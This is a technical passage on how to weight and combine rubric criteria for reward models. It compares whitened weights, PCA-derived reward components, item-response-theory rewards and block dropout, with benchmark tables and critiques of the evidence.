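Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six sets of response pairs with known preferences. They also tested the whitened uniform weights from Recursive Rubric Decomposition with the same criteria and verdicts, which provides a useful second test of that method.

| Correct preferences | Equal weights | Whitened uniform weights | Importance comparisons |
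|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 74.4% | 76.2% |
| Average | 73.0% | 74.7% | 75.7% |

Whitening improved on equal weights in all six sets, by 1.7 points on average, and importance comparisons gained 2.6 points. The lead of importance comparisons over whitening is probably slightly overstated, because Yang and colleagues chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark. However, on the four benchmarks where they varied the ratio, every value they tried from 2 upwards gave a higher average than whitening.

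The gain also depended on the model that checked the responses against the criteria. On the RM-Bench chat pairs, the gain was 2.9 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only 0.3 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Asking for all the comparisons in a single query, instead of one at a time, lowered accuracy on JudgeBench from 78.3% to 75.8%, slightly below the accuracy with equal weights.

### Decomposed reward models

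Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for separate qualities in data that record only which of two responses someone preferred. They used about 550,000 such pairs, including UltraFeedback. A language model represents each response internally as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's embedding from the preferred one's:

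$$z_i = \phi(x_i, y_i^{\text{chosen}}) - \phi(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}}).$$

They then found the principal components of these differences. Each component is a direction $w$, and $w^\top \phi(x, y)$ gives a score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, so it can serve as a small reward model. The table compares the most accurate of the top 100 components with an ordinary single-score reward model, both built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

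| Preference tested | Ordinary reward model | Most accurate component |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 73.3% | 73.5% (component 0) |
| Safety | 75.9% | 74.5% (components 0 and 8) |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% (components 9 and 26) |
| Humour and entertainment | 69.0% | 96.4% (component 9) |

Some components clearly track particular preferences, but choosing the best of 100 after seeing the results inflates the measured accuracy. The smaller tests have just over 80 pairs each, so the best of 100 components with no predictive power would get roughly 64% right by chance.

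The components can't be used directly as a list of criteria. Component 9 does best on both user-friendliness and humour, which people would usually consider different qualities. Component 0 has the largest variance because the embeddings of preferred and rejected responses differ most in that direction, but that doesn't mean people care about it most. The analysis also doesn't determine the sign of a component, so one that tracks safety could give the highest scores to the least safe responses.

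Luo and colleagues therefore get the weights from further choices by the person the model should suit:

$$k_i = \frac{e^{-L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}},$$

where $L_i$ is the error of component $i$ in predicting that person's choices. A component that predicts them well gets more weight, however little variance it has. But each weight depends only on that component's own error, so if two reward models gave identical scores, each would get the full weight. Principal components avoid exact copies because they are perpendicular to one another. A developer who used the same formula on ordinary criteria would still count duplicates twice.

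### Rewards from item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams, estimates a test-taker's ability from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply it to rubrics whose criteria a response either passes or fails. The chance that a response of quality $z$ passes criterion $j$ is

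$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. The discrimination $a_j$ says how sharply the criterion separates better responses from worse ones. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and training updates it as new verdicts come in. The reward is the quality that best explains all the verdicts on a response, combined with a prior assumption that extreme quality is rare.

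The model assumes that once quality is known, a verdict on one criterion gives no information about the verdict on another. Overlapping criteria violate this assumption. Suppose all three criteria in the running example have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and the prior has a variance of 1. A response that passes helpfulness and honesty but fails harmlessness gets an estimated quality of 0.28. If helpfulness and honesty measure the same thing, the response really has one pass and one failure, and the estimate should be 0.

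Yazdani and colleagues found that estimated quality explained 72.8% to 85.3% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. After accounting for quality, the share of pairs that still showed redundancy was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points above the chance rate among those with the most similar wording, and within 0.7 points of it among the least similar. The model therefore still counts some near-duplicates as separate evidence, and Yazdani and colleagues suggest modelling this dependence directly.

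Assuming a single quality causes a different problem for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A well-fitted model should give a discrimination near zero to any criterion unrelated to the shared quality. In the running example, harmlessness would then hardly affect the reward, much as happens with first-component weights. Yazdani and colleagues limit their method to rubrics whose criteria all indicate one quality, and note that rubrics with explicit trade-offs might need several qualities.

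In their main test, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of prompts, mostly about medicine and science, with GPT-5.5 giving the verdicts. The model trained on item-response rewards satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on the usual sum of points. With two other models the difference was close to zero (−0.2 for Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B). Each result comes from one training run. Models trained on item-response rewards also wrote shorter responses in all 12 combinations of model and prompt set, so the rewards may have discouraged padding.

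The share of criteria satisfied is a poor test of double counting. If three criteria repeat one requirement, a response that meets that requirement gets credit three times in both training and evaluation.

Yazdani and colleagues also used the model to skip criteria. After each verdict, their method chooses the criterion expected to be most informative about the quality of the current responses. Models trained with half the criteria chosen this way scored within 0.1 points of models trained on the usual sum of all the criteria. When the usual sum used a random half of the criteria, the score fell by 2.3 points. This is a good way to reduce the amount of judging, but a developer should exempt criteria that matter for their own sake. A safety criterion that nearly every response passes provides little information about quality, so the method would tend to skip it, even for the rare response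 that fails.

### Merging and dropping similar criteria

A developer who finds two criteria that measure the same thing can merge them before scoring. If they aren't identical, though, combining them into one sentence can make the new criterion hard to score. With a criterion like "clear and well organized", a judge has to decide how to score a response that is only clear. It is often better to score the two criteria separately, average the scores and give the average a single weight.

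*Rubric Dropout* tests block dropout, a way to handle similar criteria during training. A text-similarity model first compares the wording of the criteria in each rubric. Two criteria with a similarity of at least 0.62 go into the same block, along with any others linked to them. The method splits blocks that grow too large. At each training step, it leaves out whole blocks at random until about half the rubric's weight is gone, but always keeps at least three criteria.

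Two published examples show that this grouping can separate overlapping criteria and combine distinct ones. In a rubric on nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children, two criteria ask for the peak age of two to three years but ended up in different blocks, so one can remain when the other is dropped. In a rubric about rolling a die, one block contains both a criterion about multiples of 5 and a criterion about odd numbers, though a response can easily get one right and the other wrong.

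The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the models on prompts with different rubrics. For the 8-billion-parameter model, independently leaving out half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The next table shows how much block dropout added to these gains.

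| Block dropout compared with independent dropout | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | +0.8 points | +1.5 points |
| 4 billion parameters | +2.8 points | +1.8 points |
| 1.7 billion parameters | +1.9 points | +2.2 points |

All six differences in the table favour block dropout, but variation between training runs weakens this evidence. Only the 4-billion-parameter medical model had two training runs for each method. Its two runs with independent dropout scored 23.1% and 26.2%, a difference larger than any gain in the table. The model's +2.8 gain comes from comparing the later run of each method. The earlier runs favour independent dropout by 1.1 points, and averaging both runs reduces the gain to about 0.9.

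Dropout also leaves the average weights nearly unchanged. If every criterion is equally likely to be dropped, a requirement that appears in three criteria still has about three times the influence of one that appears once, averaged over many steps. Block dropout removes the whole requirement more often, so satisfying it doesn't always raise the score. This may stop a model from exploiting repeated criteria, but a developer who thinks the requirement counts too much still has to lower its weight.

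### Reasons to keep overlapping criteria

Asking about the same quality several times can reduce random error. Suppose half the variance in an honesty score is noise, so its reliability is 0.50. The average of two such scores has a reliability of 0.67 if their errors are unrelated, and the average of four has a reliability of 0.80. If the errors correlate at 0.9, as they might when a strong general impression affects every answer, averaging four scores raises reliability only to 0.52. Repetition therefore helps mainly when it brings in new raters or separate evidence.

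This is a reason to keep the extra measurements, but not to give them extra weight. Four honesty scores can share the weight of one criterion, and the composite still benefits from the more reliable average.

Fu and colleagues have one language model write criteria in five roles, and they keep similar criteria because repetition may be a sign of importance. They compared this method with one in which the model wrote criteria five times in a single general role. Both methods removed only exact duplicates and used Qwen2.5-3B to write and apply the criteria.

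| Source of the criteria | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One role, written once | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| One role, written five times | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| Five roles | 51.2% | 55.1% |

The roles clearly added something that repetition did not. But the gain could come from requirements that only one role produced rather than from the overlap. A researcher could test the argument about agreement by keeping the five roles and comparing a rubric that retains similar criteria with one that merges them.

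Even when people write criteria independently, the number who mention a requirement partly reflects how obvious it is. Five people writing criteria for medical advice might all ask for clear language, while only the pharmacist among them asks about a dangerous drug interaction. If the developer believes that agreement shows importance, they can merge the similar criteria and give the merged one more weight. This makes the decision visible, so others can question it.

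Correlated criteria can also help when training a reward model that predicts several scores. If a developer has many helpfulness ratings and few honesty ratings, learning to predict helpfulness may teach the model features that also matter for honesty, such as whether a claim is correct. This works only if the criteria share features worth learning. If raters favor longer responses on both criteria, training on both sets of ratings will strengthen the model's bias toward length. Developers can choose which scores a model learns to predict separately from how much weight each score gets in the composite, so they can train on both sets of ratings and still give helpfulness and honesty a single shared weight.

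### Better predictions and better weights

Most of these tests measure whether new weights predict preferences more accurately or lead to a model that scores higher on benchmarks. Neither result shows that the weights match what a developer values. If the people who labelled the preferences liked fluent answers, weights that count fluency twice may predict their choices better than weights that count it once.

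Preference accuracy is also insensitive to qualities that rarely differ between responses. Suppose the two responses differ in harmlessness in only 20 of a test's 1,000 pairs. Changing the weight on harmlessness, while keeping the relative weights of the other criteria fixed, can change the result for at most those 20 pairs. A composite that ignores harmlessness could therefore have an accuracy within two percentage points of one with the ideal weight.

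The result can also depend on the test. POW3R gives more weight to criteria on which responses to the same prompt get different verdicts, much like the part of CRITIC that rewards spread. In the study by Yazdani and colleagues, a model trained with POW3R satisfied about 0.9 points more of the criteria than one trained on the usual sum. In *Rubric Dropout*, where a stronger judge scored responses to new prompts, POW3R did 1.2 points worse than the usual sum. The versions and training data differed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but neither shows that the weights are right in general.

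A more direct test is to have the developer choose between responses that two sets of weights rank differently. In the earlier pair of equally helpful responses, for example, one is 1 standard deviation more honest and the other is 0.6 standard deviations more harmless. Weighting each criterion equally favours the more honest response, while weighting each factor equally favours the more harmless one. If the developer consistently picks the more honest response in pairs like this, weighting each factor equally would misstate their priorities, even if it predicted other people's preferences more accurately.
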